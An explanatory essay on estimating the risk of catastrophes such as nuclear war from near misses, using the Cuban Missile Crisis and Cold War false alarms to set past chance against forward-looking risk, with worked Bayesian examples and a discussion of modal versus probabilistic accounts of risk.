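# Past Near Misses and Forecasts of Catastrophe: How High the Risk Was and How High It Is

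## Two questions: how high the risk was and how high it is

Analysts of catastrophic risk try to estimate the probability of outcomes such as nuclear war, the loss of a spacecraft, or human extinction. Many of these outcomes have never happened, so much of the evidence comes from near misses. After a near miss, we can ask how likely the catastrophe was at the time and how likely it is in some future period, such as the next ten years. People easily confuse these two questions, partly because the word "risk" can refer to either, but their answers can be very different.

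The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a good case for telling the two questions apart. An American spy plane had found the Soviet Union installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from the US coast. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons at the time and the Soviets about 3,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, but Kennedy then settled on a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The men who managed the crisis avoided war but never agreed on how close it had come.

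### What the participants thought, and what they did not know

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, reported that during the Cuban missile crisis the president thought the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at up to one in 100. C. Douglas Dillon, who sat on the committee that advised Kennedy during the crisis, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking that he might not live out the week. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman presents these views together in a chapter on whether an engineering method for estimating accident risks can work for nuclear war.

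Kennedy spoke of war and Bundy of nuclear war, but this probably explains little of the gap between their estimates. James Scouras argues in *Framing the Questions* that if the Soviets had started a conventional war, perhaps in Berlin, it would very likely have turned nuclear. Kennedy's wording also changes in retelling. In 1997, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, gave Kennedy's figure as one in three for *nuclear* war. The timing of the estimates matters more. Kennedy gave Sorensen his odds after the crisis, Bundy's figure comes from a 1988 book, and Dillon and McNamara were also looking back, so all four men knew how the crisis had ended.

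In October 1962 they also had no idea of two sets of Soviet weapons.

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, when it had to surface at night to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) used Soviet submariners' recollections to reconstruct what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying planes and cannon fire. He took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so he could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the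 torpedo, and the Americans noticed nothing. A Russian journalist published a version of the story in 1995, but it was widely debated only after a conference in Havana in 2002. The evidence is thinner than the story's fame suggests, because the submariners who confirm the order did not witness the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov, who did, avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo in his one known public talk about that night.

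The other weapons were on the island. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for battlefield use: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American intelligence detected none of them. Reconnaissance photographs showed a launcher for the short-range rockets as early as 25 October, but planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads had come with it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept recommending air strikes and an invasion. Former American officials learned of the warheads in January 1992, from a Soviet general at an earlier Havana conference.

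Historians still dispute whether Soviet commanders on Cuba had authority to fire these weapons. The general said they had oral permission to do so if the Americans landed. A similar written order exists only as an unsigned draft, and on 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding their use without its approval. The Archive takes the cable as indirect evidence that the commanders expected to use the warheads, and concludes that in all likelihood they would have. That seems a fair reading, although the cable would also have lowered the risk somewhat if the commanders were going to obey it.

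Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (Foreign Affairs, 2012) that these discoveries had "done nothing to lengthen" the odds Kennedy gave. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, based his estimate on the submarine and on the Cuban gunners firing at American aircraft. In a passage reproduced in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he put the risk at far more than one in 100, and on the worst day above the one in ten that another official, Paul Nitze, had given. Scouras finds it unclear whether full knowledge would have raised or lowered Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate, because both men could have allowed for dangers of this general kind without knowing the details. He thinks one could still argue for either figure.

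Some of the secrets suggested that war had been less likely. In 1987 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state in 1962, disclosed that Kennedy had been willing, if the crisis dragged on, to propose a public trade of American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba. Bundy published his estimate of one in 100 a year after that disclosure, and several years before the news about the torpedoes and the battlefield warheads.

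### Four quantities

At least four different numbers are in play in this argument:

- The estimate made at the time: how probable a participant thought war was in October 1962, on what he then knew.
- The past chance: how likely war was, given the conditions that then held, including those nobody in Washington knew about. The torpedo on B-59 counted towards it all along.
- The retrospective estimate: a present estimate of that past chance, made with knowledge gained since.
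- The forward-looking estimate: the probability, on all present evidence, that a nuclear war will happen in a stated future period.

James Blight and janet Lang, who organised a series of conferences on the crisis, think that if it could be run 100 times under the same conditions, 95 of the runs would end in nuclear war. Their figure and Bundy's are both estimates of how high the risk was at the time, so at least one is badly wrong.

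Hellman works out a small part of such an estimate. Suppose that two officers on B-59 both had to agree before the torpedo could be fired, and that each had an even chance of favouring it. The chance that both would agree is then about 25 percent. This is crude, and Hellman himself flags the assumption that everyone had to agree. It also treats the officers' decisions as independent, although in the Archive's account one persuaded the other. And firing one nuclear torpedo at a destroyer would not by itself be a full nuclear war. But the exercise is useful because critics can see which step to dispute, which they cannot do with "one in 100".

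A new document from a Moscow archive could raise or lower the estimate of the risk on 27 October, but it cannot change how dangerous that day was. The estimate of future risk is even less certain, because it also depends on what has changed since. Someone could consistently agree with Kennedy about 1962 and think the next ten years fairly safe because they consider a comparable crisis unlikely, or agree with Bundy about 1962 and expect a run of worse crises. Scouras therefore treats the relevance of the 1962 risk to future risk as a separate problem from finding out what the 1962 risk was.

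### Chance and degree of belief

All this assumes that a past chance is a feature of the situation, while an estimate is somebody's opinion. In *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, a speaker named Lisa gives a 50 percent probability of heads for a coin toss. She may only be reporting her own confidence, which philosophers call a degree of belief. Or she may be making the stronger claim that the situation itself makes heads 50 percent likely, whatever she thinks. Philosophers call that feature of the situation a chance. A degree of belief can differ from the chance. If Lisa knows that the coin is bent but not which way, she may reasonably be 50 percent confident of heads although the chance is 70 percent or 30 percent.

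The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, worked out how chance and degree of belief connect. Roughly, a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no information about whether it happened, should have a degree of belief in it equal to that chance. We do have that information about October 1962, because we know that no nuclear war broke out. The right degree of belief that one did is therefore zero or very nearly zero, whether the chance was one in 100 or 95 in 100.

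Chances also change over time. In Lewis's example, a man walks through a labyrinth, and his chance of reaching the centre by noon rises or falls with each turn he takes. After noon, he has either reached it or he has not. Lewis held that past events have a chance of either 0 or 1, as *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* explains, so today's chance of a war in 1962 is 0. The chance on the morning of 27 October 1962 is a separate quantity, and the peaceful outcome did not change it.

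One difficulty is that Lewis also held that chance and determinism are incompatible. If the state of the world in early October 1962 already determined everything that followed, then on his view the chance of war was zero from the start, and Dillon was right, though almost certainly not for this reason. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) notes that there is little agreement about what chance is, although quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both rely on it.

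One way round the problem is to describe the situation coarsely, holding the weapons, the orders and the people fixed but leaving the small accidents of timing open. The past chance can then lie between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world, but it depends on which details are held fixed. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was a given by 27 October, but a month earlier it might have looked like luck. The blocked stairway looks like luck on almost any description. So anyone who states a past chance has to say which moment it belongs to and what they are holding fixed, and much of the disagreement about 1962 may come from people making these choices differently without saying so.

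### A worked example

All four numbers can be calculated in an example with two revolvers that look alike. One has rounds in 1 of its 6 chambers, the other in 3 of 6. A man picks one of them with equal probability, spins the cylinder, fires once at himself and survives.

Before the shot, the probability that he holds the more dangerous revolver is 50 percent. This is the prior: the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in. His estimate at the time of the chance of death is the average over the two revolvers:

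½ × 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 1/3, or 33 percent.

Just before the spin, the chance itself was either 17 percent or 50 percent, not 33 percent, depending on which revolver he had picked up.

Survival is evidence about which one that was. The safer revolver spares him five times in six, the more dangerous one only half the time. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

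P(more dangerous, given survival) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 5/6) = 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

The retrospective estimate of the chance of death uses these new weights:

3/8 × 3/6 + 5/8 × 1/6 = 7/24, or 29 percent.

So survival lowers the estimate only slightly, from 33 to 29 percent. If somebody then opens the revolver and counts three rounds, the retrospective estimate rises to 50 percent, even though the man survived. McNamara was in roughly this position in Havana in 1992.

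The forward-looking estimate depends on what happens next:

| What happens next | Probability of death at a second shot |
|---|---|
| He spins the same revolver and fires again | 29% |
| He fires the same revolver again without spinning | 35% |
| He takes the other revolver, spins and fires | 37.5% |
| Somebody takes the revolvers away | 0% |

The 35 percent assumes that whoever loaded the revolver chose the chambers at random. It is higher than 29 percent because the first shot has used up an empty chamber. Every row has the same past and the same retrospective estimate of 29 percent. That estimate also serves as a forecast only in the first row, where the man repeats the same procedure with the same revolver.

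### Event rate, escalation probability and the stated period

In the revolver case somebody always pulls the trigger. Nuclear crises come at irregular intervals, and a forecast has to cover how often they come as well as how they end. A dangerous event is one that could lead to the catastrophe, whatever its outcome. The event rate, r, is the chance per year that such an event occurs. The escalation probability, q, is the chance that the event, once it has occurred, ends in the catastrophe. If no year holds more than one dangerous event, the chance of catastrophe in one year is

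annual risk = r × q.

Hellman divides the problem in the same way, into the rate of major crises (r) and the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear war (q). The participants' figures from 1962 are estimates of q only. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis of that size comes once in 50 years, so that r is 0.02. The annual risk is then about 0.67 percent with Kennedy's lower figure of one in three for q, and 0.02 percent with Bundy's one in 100. The two forecasts differ by the same factor as the two estimates of q. An error in r would distort the forecast just as much, and learning more about B-59 would not correct it.

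An annual figure also has to be turned into a figure for the period that somebody cares about. If the annual risk stays the same for T years, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is

1 − (1 − rq)^T.

An annual risk of 1 percent comes to about 10 percent over ten years and 57 percent over 85 years, roughly a lifetime. Two people who put the probability of nuclear war at 57 percent and 1 percent might therefore agree completely, if the first means over a lifetime and the second means per year. This is why Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war", which makes no sense without a period of time. Scouras adds that with any constant annual risk above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100 percent as the period gets longer.

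Estimates of past risk also depend on the period they cover. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk of nuclear war in the 66 years from 1955, although it made up only 0.13 percent of that time. Kennedy's odds of one in three are therefore compatible with an annual risk below 1 percent, because they cover a few weeks of acute crisis and most years have no such weeks.

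## What makes an event a near miss

A near miss is a dangerous event that did not end in the catastrophe. The Cuban Missile Crisis fits that definition, and so does a computer error that put American nuclear forces on alert for a few minutes in 1979. Few people would call the two equally near. But "near" has at least three meanings, and an event can be near in one of them and remote in the others:

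- High escalation probability: once the event had begun, the catastrophe was likely to follow.
- A small change: only a few facts would have had to be different for the catastrophe to happen.
- Closeness in space or time: the danger passed within a short distance, or the catastrophe was minutes away.

Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well enough to know that it will miss Earth on a given pass, the chance of an impact on that pass is practically zero, even if the asteroid comes between Earth and the Moon. Astronomers also learn very little from the pass about how often asteroids hit Earth. They get that rate from telescope surveys, which count the asteroids of each size and trace their orbits, and one more sighting hardly changes the count.

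A lottery ticket can be a small change away from winning even though it had almost no chance. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets, numbered 000000 to 999999, and draws 482917. The holder of 482916 missed by one digit and would have won if one ball had bounced slightly differently. Her chance of winning was still one in a million, the same as everyone else's. In every draw, 54 tickets differ from the winning number in exactly one digit (six positions, with nine wrong digits for each), and their holders learn nothing about the odds from having come so close.

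The escalation probability can also be high when an event never seemed close to catastrophe. If an infection kills half the people who catch it, a patient who recovers had a 50 percent chance of dying, even if she was never within days of death.

Only the escalation probability goes into a forecast of annual risk, as q in r × q. The other two kinds of nearness matter to a forecaster only as evidence about that probability. Unfortunately, they are much easier to observe, so stories about near misses tend to emphasize times and distances.

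### How easily it could have happened

Some philosophers think that the risk of an event depends on how much would have to change in the actual world for it to happen. The less would have to change, the higher the risk. Pritchard (2022) defends this modal account in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*. He imagines a lottery that everybody has to enter and whose winner dies horribly. Each entrant's probability of death is tiny, but only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for any given person to die, so Pritchard concludes that everybody who plays is at high risk.

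On the rival probabilistic account, the risk of an event is higher the more probable the event is, given the evidence. The two accounts usually give the same result, because improbable events would usually require big changes to the world. In Pritchard's example, the world would have to be radically different for him to win Olympic gold in the 100 metres.

In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) examine two cases that Pritchard designed so that the accounts would yield different results. In one, a hidden bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, at odds of 14 million to one. In the other, it explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen chooses to say a sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for both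 and finds the lottery bomb "clearly far more risky". Ebert and colleagues put the cases to 105 people. Most judged the two risks equal, though respondents tended to prefer facing the second bomb. Some of that preference may come from not believing the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a ten-goal upset, and the chance of three independent events at those odds all happening is about one in 125 billion.

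Ebert and colleagues also raise a better objection: the probabilistic account conflicts with a common way of reasoning. People often conclude that a risk is low because each way the bad outcome could happen has a low risk. Some regulators consider risks one at a time and ignore any that fall below a set threshold, and criminal courts apply the standard of reasonable doubt to each element of a crime separately. If risk is probability, this reasoning is a mistake, because small probabilities can add up to a large one. On the modal account it is valid, because the risk that either of two things happens is the higher of the two risks.

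For catastrophes, though, this seems to count in favour of probability. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. Suppose the scenarios were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of happening in a given period. The chance of at least one happening would then be 13 percent. An analyst using the modal account would have to rate the overall danger no higher than that of the single worst scenario.

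The main problem with the modal account is that it makes everything that actually happens maximally risky, since no change is needed to get from the actual world to itself. Ebert and colleagues describe a woman who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house and wonders whether it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be, so she cannot call the risk low unless she already believes there is no asbestos. Pritchard replies that she can still make a reasonable assessment from limited information, even if it turns out to be wrong. She can, but this doesn't help her much, because on his account "the risk is low" still implies "there is no asbestos", and she wanted a judgement of risk because she didn't know whether there was any.

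In *Are all truths maximally risky?*, Grossi (2025) accepts this consequence and argues that modal and probabilistic risk are both legitimate notions. He also notes that the modal risk in the deadly lottery stays the same however many tickets there are. Modal risk therefore cannot serve as an escalation probability, because a probability would be lower with a billion tickets than with a thousand.

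*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, an unsigned manuscript, raises the further objection that a radically transformed world is by definition very different from ours, so the modal account would count every radical upheaval as low-risk. This objection is less convincing, because Pritchard, in a passage the manuscript quotes, measures closeness by how much has to change to reach the other world. One officer's wrong decision could be a small change with enormous effects.

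The asbestos problem largely disappears when the event is a past near miss, because we know that the catastrophe did not happen. The modal account can therefore describe how easily the events of 1962 might have led to catastrophe. Forecasters don't know the outcome, and they need a probability.

Pritchard's account is still useful for thinking about safeguards. He describes a nuclear power station whose safety system is very unlikely to fail. Without a backup, a disaster is only one failure away. A second system that starts when the first fails makes the disaster less likely and also more remote, because two things have to go wrong. For any near miss, it is therefore useful to ask how many more things would have had to go wrong.

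### Asking how a past event could have been worse

*Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company RMS, recommends that insurers use "downward counterfactual analysis", in which an analyst asks how small changes could have made a past event worse. Psychologists find that people more often ask how a bad event could have turned out better.

On 7 July 2017 the pilot of an Air Canada flight approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway on which four full airliners were waiting to take off. According to Lloyd's, air traffic control ordered him to abort when he was 30 metres above the ground, and he would have hit the third plane if he had pulled up five seconds later. The collision could have been the worst aviation disaster in history, involving more than 500 passengers. Because it didn't happen, it doesn't appear in any record of losses.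 Lloyd's wants insurers to keep an alternative claims book that includes plausible losses like this, because otherwise a lucky run of years can make a danger look smaller than it is.

The method can also reveal a new kind of disaster before it happens. In December 1994 hijackers seized a passenger jet in Algiers and planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. An informant had warned the French authorities, who sent commandos to storm the plane while it refuelled in Marseille. An insurer who had asked how that hijacking could have ended would have considered an attack much like those of 11 September 2001.

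But imagining a worse outcome doesn't show how high the risk was unless we also estimate how likely that outcome was. Suppose that pilots who line up with a taxiway pull up in time 999 times in 1,000. The chance of a disaster on the San Francisco approach was then one in 1,000. If they pull up in time only nine times in ten, the chance was one in ten, even with the same five-second margin. Analysts who look only for worse outcomes will also overestimate the risk, unless they allow for the real disasters that could just as easily not have happened.

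### Four false alarms

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the think tank Chatham House by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues, lists 13 incidents in which they think states came near to using nuclear weapons. In four of them, people or machines mistook something harmless for a missile attack.

On 9 November 1979, a tape of an exercise scenario caused computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, to show a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went to the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which a president can direct a war took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The satellites provided a check on the computers, and if that check had failed too,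 a launch would still have needed an order from the president.

Another false alarm followed on 3 June 1980. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to the news that Soviet submarines had launched 220 missiles. A faulty computer chip had produced the warning. Accounts differ on some details, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which relies mainly on official papers, including a memo that the defence secretary sent Carter four days later. As before, officers could compare the display with the warning sensors, which showed no attack, and only the president could have ordered a launch.

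On the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later said that he broke protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. The Arms Control Association quotes his reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." If he had passed it on, his superiors could still have doubted it or waited for ground radar to confirm the missiles. A Soviet launch would also have required a decision by the country's leadership, and nobody knows how they would have reacted.

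The last of the four, on 25 January 1995, began with a real rocket that scientists had launched from Norway. On Russian radar it looked like the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his nuclear command system. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account, he had ten minutes to decide, and with two minutes left an officer told him that the rocket posed no threat. Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, sets alarming accounts like this one beside others in which the Russians saw "within minutes" that there was no danger. The accounts may agree on the timing, since eight minutes is "within minutes". Yeltsin himself was the remaining safeguard, with only a single rocket to react to, and the accounts disagree about how likely he would have been to fire if the all-clear had come late.

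All four alarms were close to war in time, because a missile attack leaves only minutes for a decision. It is harder to say whether only a small change separated them from war. A different decision by Petrov would have been a small change, but it would have led only to a report to Moscow, and a war would have required several more errors.

How much the later checks help depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose a false alarm has to get past three checks before anybody launches, and each check fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a launch, and an alarm that has got past the first check still has only a one in 100 chance of causing one. But fear during a crisis could weaken all three checks at once. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, one false alarm in ten leads to a launch. The same computer fault is therefore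 more dangerous in a tense year than in a calm one. This is partly why a later Chatham House study compared the incidents of 1983 and 1995, which happened in very different security environments.

### Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that "individual decision-making, often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance" has prevented disaster several times, so a shared belief in deterrence is not the only plausible reason why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author, extended the argument in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), warning that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

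The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) disagrees. In *"On the brink"—really?*, he reviews the alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 and argues that the peaceful outcomes were not a matter of luck. He thinks the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved prudently, with rare exceptions.

The false alarms provide evidence for both views. In 1979 and 1980, people checked a warning against other data that were there for that purpose, which supports Tertrais. Petrov's case supports Lewis and colleagues much better because, by his own account, he did not follow the procedure. What the 1995 alarm shows depends on which account of it is right.

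Much of the disagreement is about whether a sensible officer counts as a safeguard. If nine in ten Soviet officers would also have doubted an attack with only five missiles, then Petrov's refusal to pass the alert on was fairly reliable, whatever the rules said. If most of them would have passed it on, the Soviet Union was lucky in who was on duty that night, and the danger depended on what Moscow would have done with the report. Lewis and colleagues ask how long such cautious judgements can continue, and whether they can be expected in every country with nuclear weapons. Tertrais would need reassuring answers to both questions before he could base a forecast on his verdict about the past.

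"Luck" is ambiguous in the same way as "near". An outcome can be lucky because disaster was probable, or because a small change would have led to disaster. Somebody could accept that a different decision by one officer would have led to war in 1983 and still think, as Tertrais does, that almost any officer would have decided as Petrov did.

### Sixty incidents and no scores

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, perhaps the largest such dataset at the time. They did not score how close each incident came to war. They explain that turning the list into a probability would require such scores, but that closeness depends on subtle historical interpretation and experts disagree about it, with Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other. Any probabilities would have involved a lot of guesswork and would probably have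 been badly wrong.

Baum and colleagues theorize that a state starts a nuclear war when its inclination to use nuclear weapons rises above its threshold for using them. The closeness of an incident would be the remaining gap between the two. Incidents are hard to score because historians cannot observe either quantity directly. Even for the submarine B-59, Baum and colleagues found conflicting accounts of whether the captain crossed his threshold.

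The dataset also covers very different kinds of incident: international crises, technical faults, weapons accidents and the activities of terrorist groups. Lewis and colleagues have a much shorter list, partly because they were interested in misjudgement. They left out weapons accidents, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought misperception had not driven it. So the number of near misses depends heavily on what the compiler is looking for.

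Lists of near misses also draw on one another, so an incident that appears on several may rest on a single account. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Close Calls*, a timeline from a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear risk, takes most of its reports from three other organisations and one book.

Secrecy also leaves gaps in the record. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that there were none. The political scientist Andrew Bennett expects the true number of close calls to be higher than public sources can show, and suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on nuclear risk. Such a list would raise the estimate of how often dangerous events happen, but its effect on the escalation probability depends on which incidents are missing. The average dangerous event was less likely to end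 in war than the public record suggests if the missing incidents are mostly routine alarms that officers dismissed in seconds, but more likely if governments have hidden the worst ones.

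## What survival and near misses show about risk

None of the incidents on these lists ended in nuclear war, and nobody disputes that, though historians can argue about every incident. The absence of nuclear war is also evidence about the risk, and it is simplest to assess that evidence before adding any near misses.

Take a record of 70 years without the catastrophe, roughly the time for which Washington and Moscow have both had large nuclear arsenals. If the annual risk was the same number p in every year, the probability of getting through all 70 years was

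(1 − p)^70.

| Annual risk | Probability of 70 years without the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 4.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if a result as extreme as the one they observed would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under it. By that standard, 70 years of survival rule out a constant annual risk above about 4 percent. Dividing three by the number of years gives roughly the same limit. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gives a similar figure for a different catastrophe, a general conventional war between the great powers. Sixty-six years without one are compatible with any annual probability from 0 to 4.4 percent.

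The lower risks in the table are much harder to tell apart. An annual risk of 1 percent is 100 times as high as one of 0.01 percent, but surviving 70 years is only twice as probable under the lower figure. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out 1 percent by the same standard, and about 30,000 years to rule out 0.01 percent.

So survival gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about RHIC, an American particle collider that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had noted that similar collisions happen in nature without disastrous results, and from this they derived a bound of 2 in 100 million for the ten years that the collider was to run. That bound was compatible with a risk of zero. Anyone relying on a bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead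 if the risk were that high. The bound for nuclear war offers very little comfort, because an annual risk of 4.2 percent would mean a 35 percent chance of war in the next ten years.

### How far survival should change an opinion

An analyst needs a prior to estimate the risk. Suppose she thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 10, 1, 0.1 or 0.01 percent. Her estimate is the average, 2.8 percent. After 70 years of survival, Bayes' rule gives almost no probability to the 10 percent hypothesis, 20 percent to the 1 percent hypothesis, and about 40 percent to each of the other two. Her estimate falls by a factor of 11, to 0.25 percent, mostly because the highest hypothesis has been almost ruled out.

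A colleague has a much narrower prior. He is as confident that the annual risk is about 1 percent as if he had seen ten catastrophes in 1,000 similar years. When he takes full account of the same 70 years without a catastrophe, his estimate falls only to 10 in 1,070, or 0.93 percent.

Survival can also leave people less certain about how large a risk is. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) estimates the probability that a type of European cargo spacecraft explodes while re-entering the atmosphere, starting from a prior based on expert judgement. All five of the spacecraft re-entered without exploding. This lowered the average estimate to 10 percent, but the uncertainty around it grew, because the safe re-entries were somewhat at odds with the prior. The updated 95 percent credible interval was 2 to 25 percent.

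Lundgren applies the same reasoning to a single event, the Cuban Missile Crisis. He starts from about 21 percent, the average of Bundy's estimate of 1 percent and 41.7 percent, the midpoint of Kennedy's range. He assumes that a war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of all such provocations would have led to nuclear war. Because no such provocation occurred, he lowers his estimate to 11.5 percent.

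One peaceful outcome halves the estimate because Lundgren's prior allows for every possible probability of a provocation and gives extra weight to values near 0 and 100 percent. The absence of a provocation makes the high values much less likely. If either Bundy's 1 percent or the 41.7 percent were exactly right, with equal probability, the starting estimate would be the same, but the peaceful outcome would lower it only to 16 percent. Lundgren may also have counted the peaceful outcome twice, since both men already knew of it when they gave their figures.

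### Adding near misses

A record with no catastrophes gives analysts little data for estimating risk. Road-safety researchers have the same problem with crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any one moment of driving between one in a billion and one in a million, so even enormous datasets yield noisy estimates. The paper proposes using near misses as additional data.

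To do this for nuclear war, we can estimate r and q separately. Suppose we know nothing about a probability beforehand and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the event then happens s times in n trials, the estimate of its probability is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The result is the same as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this formula as a common choice in safety work, where a simple count of failures would give zero probability of failure to anything that has not yet failed.

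Now suppose that k of the past T years contained a dangerous event, that no year contained more than one, and that none of the events ended in the catastrophe. For the event rate, the trials are the years, and k of them had an event:

r = (1 + k) / (2 + T).

For the escalation probability, the trials are the k dangerous events, and none of them escalated:

q = 1 / (2 + k).

If our uncertainty about r is independent of our uncertainty about q, we can multiply the two estimates to get the annual risk. For T = 70:

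| Near-miss years (k) | Event rate (r) | Escalation probability (q) | Annual risk (r × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 50% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 33% | 0.93% |
| 10 | 15% | 8.3% | 1.27% |
| 30 | 43% | 3.1% | 1.35% |

Near misses are therefore bad news about r and good news about q. The bad news is slightly stronger, so the annual risk rises with k, but it can never exceed 1/72, or 1.39 percent. We can see why by rewriting it as

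annual risk = 1/72 × (1 + k) / (2 + k).

The second factor is one half when there are no near misses and approaches 1 as they accumulate, so near misses can at most double the estimate, however many historians discover.

Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, uses this model to argue that a long list of near misses should lower our estimate of the chance that the next high-risk year ends in catastrophe. He has the impression that some people conclude the opposite. He compares two hypotheses, that 50 percent of high-risk years end in catastrophe and that 5 percent do. Twenty high-risk years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as probable under the second. Near misses do raise his estimate of the risk in any given future year, but only because they make another high-risk year more likely. He adds that a long run of near misses should make us doubt that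 they came so close to catastrophe.

The effect of a near miss on the estimated annual risk depends on whether it is old or new. When historians find an old near miss in the archives, k rises while T stays the same, so the estimate always rises. When a near miss happens in a new year, T rises too, because we have also survived another year. After 70 years with no near misses, one in the 71st year raises the estimate from 0.69 to 0.91 percent. After 70 years with ten, another lowers it slightly, from 1.27 to 1.26 percent. In this example, a new near miss lowers the estimate if there have already been at least seven, but a year without one would always lower it more.

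### How much depends on the assumptions

The limit of a factor of two comes from the uniform prior on q, which implies that before seeing any evidence we expect half of all dangerous events to end in catastrophe. Few people who know anything about military safeguards would start there. Grilo gives a more general formula in which analysts can choose their own starting estimates. Near misses can then multiply the annual risk by up to 1 divided by the starting estimate of q. (His post puts the starting estimate of r there by mistake, which makes no difference when both are one half.)

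Suppose an analyst starts with a q of 1 percent. In Grilo's formula, her estimate of q after k near misses is 1/(100 + k), so ten near misses lower it from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. They also raise r from 1.4 to 15 percent, so her estimate of the annual risk rises tenfold, from 0.014 to 0.14 percent. Near misses raise her estimate of annual risk by a much larger factor than that of someone who initially expected half of all crises to end in war, although her estimate remains lower.

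Uniform priors also give different answers depending on how finely we divide the problem. If we give each of the 14 scenarios from Baum and colleagues its own r and q with uniform priors, and none has produced even a near miss in 70 years, the annual risk of nuclear war is about 9 percent. With a single r and q, the same record gives 0.69 percent. The higher figure is more than double the bound from survival alone because the 14 sets of priors together imply, before we consider the record, that a war is almost certain to start in any given year.

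Engineers who know more about their systems avoid uniform priors. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe reactor accidents as minor ones that escalated, similar to the way r and q are used for crises, but bases its priors on engineering judgement about core melts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) requires much less from experts. An expert might be 90 percent confident that fewer than one unsafe state in 1,000 leads to a catastrophic failure. The method then uses the prior that gives the highest estimate of q while still fitting that statement. After ten unsafe states without a catastrophic failure, the estimate is about 0.5 percent, compared with 8.3 percent with a uniform prior. The method uses the expert's statement conservatively, but it doesn't correct for an expert's overconfidence.

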